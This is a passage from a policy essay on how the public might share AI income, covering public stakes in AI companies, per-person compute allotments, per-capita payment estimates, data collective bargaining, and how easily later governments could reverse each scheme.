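Public ownership has supporters in both American parties and in the industry. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own 50% of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values this stake at $7 trillion. President Trump has said he wants the public to get a cut of the AI boom, and his administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. In a survey of Americans, 69% supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

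OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes its own version, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, including those with no investments. The Decoder reports that the company also suggests higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have less generous motives, and may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned half of both companies would lose money whenever it delayed a dangerous model or let in a cheap Chinese one. Alaska's fund has much less of this problem, because it invests in a wide range of assets.

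*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that government stakes are good for democracy. That depends on who votes the shares. If presidential appointees had voted a 50% stake, they might have been able to replace Amodei when he refused the Pentagon's terms. Non-voting shares would avoid this, but the public would then receive income while the present owners kept control.

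A government could also give each citizen shares directly. In 1992, Russia gave its people vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers built up large holdings. A rule against selling would prevent that, though it would also stop a poor family from cashing in its shares in an emergency.

### A personal share of computing capacity

People could receive computing time instead of money. Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or give away. OpenAI's new policy paper is vaguer and compares access to AI with literacy and electricity.

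If a fifth of the existing AI computing capacity in the United States were divided equally among its 340 million people, each would get only about 12 minutes a day on the equivalent of one H100 chip. This assumes that 72% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 are in the country, which would give it the equivalent of about 14 million H100s.

Twelve minutes is of little use to one person, but people could pool their time. About 1,900 people together would have as much computing speed as the sixteen chips on which one user ran Kimi K3, so a small town or a union branch could run its own capable model. This is the only form of income sharing that also addresses how many agents each side can run. But people short of money would probably sell their time, and the buyers would include the companies that already have the most computing power.

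The scheme would also need somebody to run the machines. If a cloud company ran them under a government contract, the company or the government could cut people off as quickly as Fable 5's users lost access in June. It would be safer for the state to own the chips, but it would have to keep replacing them. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, as Albrecht estimates, they would keep about a sixth of it after five years.

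### How much each person would get

Suppose the American economy produces $30 trillion a year and 30% of that, or $9 trillion, is income from AI. If the public owns a fifth of this income, it receives $1.8 trillion a year, or about $5,300 for each of 340 million people.

| Public's share of AI income | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1,300 |
| 10% | $2,600 |
| 20% | $5,300 |
| 50% | $13,200 |
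| 100% | $26,500 |

If the public received 20% of AI income, a family of four would get about $21,200. That would lift many families out of poverty, but few could live on it comfortably without wages. The size of the economy matters as much as the public's share. If output doubled and AI earned 60% of it, the same 20% share would provide $21,200 for each person instead of each family of four.

The example assumes that companies pay out everything they earn, but AI companies are now spending enormous sums on chips and data centres, so their shareholders may get no cash for years. Sanders's $7 trillion fund gives a nearer-term estimate. If it paid out about 4% of its value a year, roughly what Alaska's fund sent to the state, each American would receive about $850 a year.

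Most countries have no leading AI company. In a country with 70 million people and a $3.5 trillion economy, where income from AI is also 30% of output, a fifth of that income would be worth $3,000 per person. But if nine-tenths of the income goes to companies abroad, the government can claim a fifth of only the rest, and the payment falls to $300. The government could buy shares in foreign companies instead, but to replace the missing $189 billion a year at a 5% return, it would have to spend about $3.8 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

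Such a country has two better options. It can tax AI where people use it, though the United States has threatened tariffs over similar taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, since a market the size of the European Union is harder to threaten. It can also demand a stake in what companies build on its territory. Its bargaining position would then depend on having land and electricity that AI companies need. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth (Byrne, 2026).

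### Bargaining over data

AI companies also need information that people produce. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary communities should form organisations to negotiate over the use of that information. These organisations would hold their members' data and could refuse to supply it. As well as payment, they could ask for limits on what a company does with a model or for reports on how people use it.

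One person's data is worth very little to a company that has everyone else's, but people can deal with this by bargaining as a group. Information also costs almost nothing to copy, so its price in a competitive market falls towards zero. People can deal with that by keeping their data private until a company agrees to terms.

Unlike Alaskans in 2016, a group like this would have something to withhold. If a company broke the agreement, a nurses' organisation could stop sending it records of how nurses handle difficult cases. The records would be most valuable where they contained practical knowledge that nobody had yet written down, because that is where AI is weakest.

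The law may prevent competing producers from agreeing on terms as a group, because they can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to declare such groups legal. The AI companies want similar protection for their safety talks, but producers have the better claim to it, since each is far weaker than the company it negotiates with. Producers could abuse an exemption too, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that workers' groups can become harmful cartels.

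A bigger problem is that withholding data may become less effective over time. Companies have already trained on most of the public web, and a boycott can't undo that. They can also use distillation, which trains one model on another's output, or train models on tasks such as programming where a computer can check the answer. If AI comes to do its own research, it will need less from people. Charging for data could also hurt small developers, who can't pay what Google can. Vincent and colleagues propose that some groups let everyone except the market leaders use their data freely.

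### What a later government could take back

| Scheme | Income for the public | Control for the public | How a later government could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Falls with token prices unless use grows as fast | None | Repeal the tax, or spend the money on something else |
| Progressive capital tax | Potentially very large, if countries cooperate | Some, if people receive capital and not just cash | Cut the rate, perhaps to attract investment |
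| Public fund | Large, if the companies make profits and pay them out | Depends on who votes the shares | Stop the payments in the annual budget, or sell the fund |
| Compute allotment | Whatever the time would sell for | Over one's own tasks | Close the accounts, unless people hold the chips |
| Data bargaining | Uneven, and highest for people with rare information | Some say over how companies use AI | Let companies use the data without permission |

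The schemes that could pay the most are fairly easy to cancel. A constitutional rule would make a fund safer if it protected the payments as well as the principal. Shares held in each person's own name would be safer still in the United States, where the constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. A promised benefit has much less protection. In 1960, the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to their future Social Security pensions, even though they have paid into the system.

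Both protections depend on a government that obeys its courts. Data bargaining depends less on such a government, because people can keep new information to themselves regardless of the law. But it would probably pay most people little, and its leverage would shrink as AI improved. It might be most useful early on, while companies still need the data, for winning shares or legal rights that last longer.

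Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some power even after their work loses its value, because the ability to cause damage can remain widespread. They hope societies could find a way to turn that ability into a say over laws and resources without devastating the world. This would be an uncomfortable way to secure people's income, because the more damage ordinary people could do with AI, the stronger the case for restricting their access to it.
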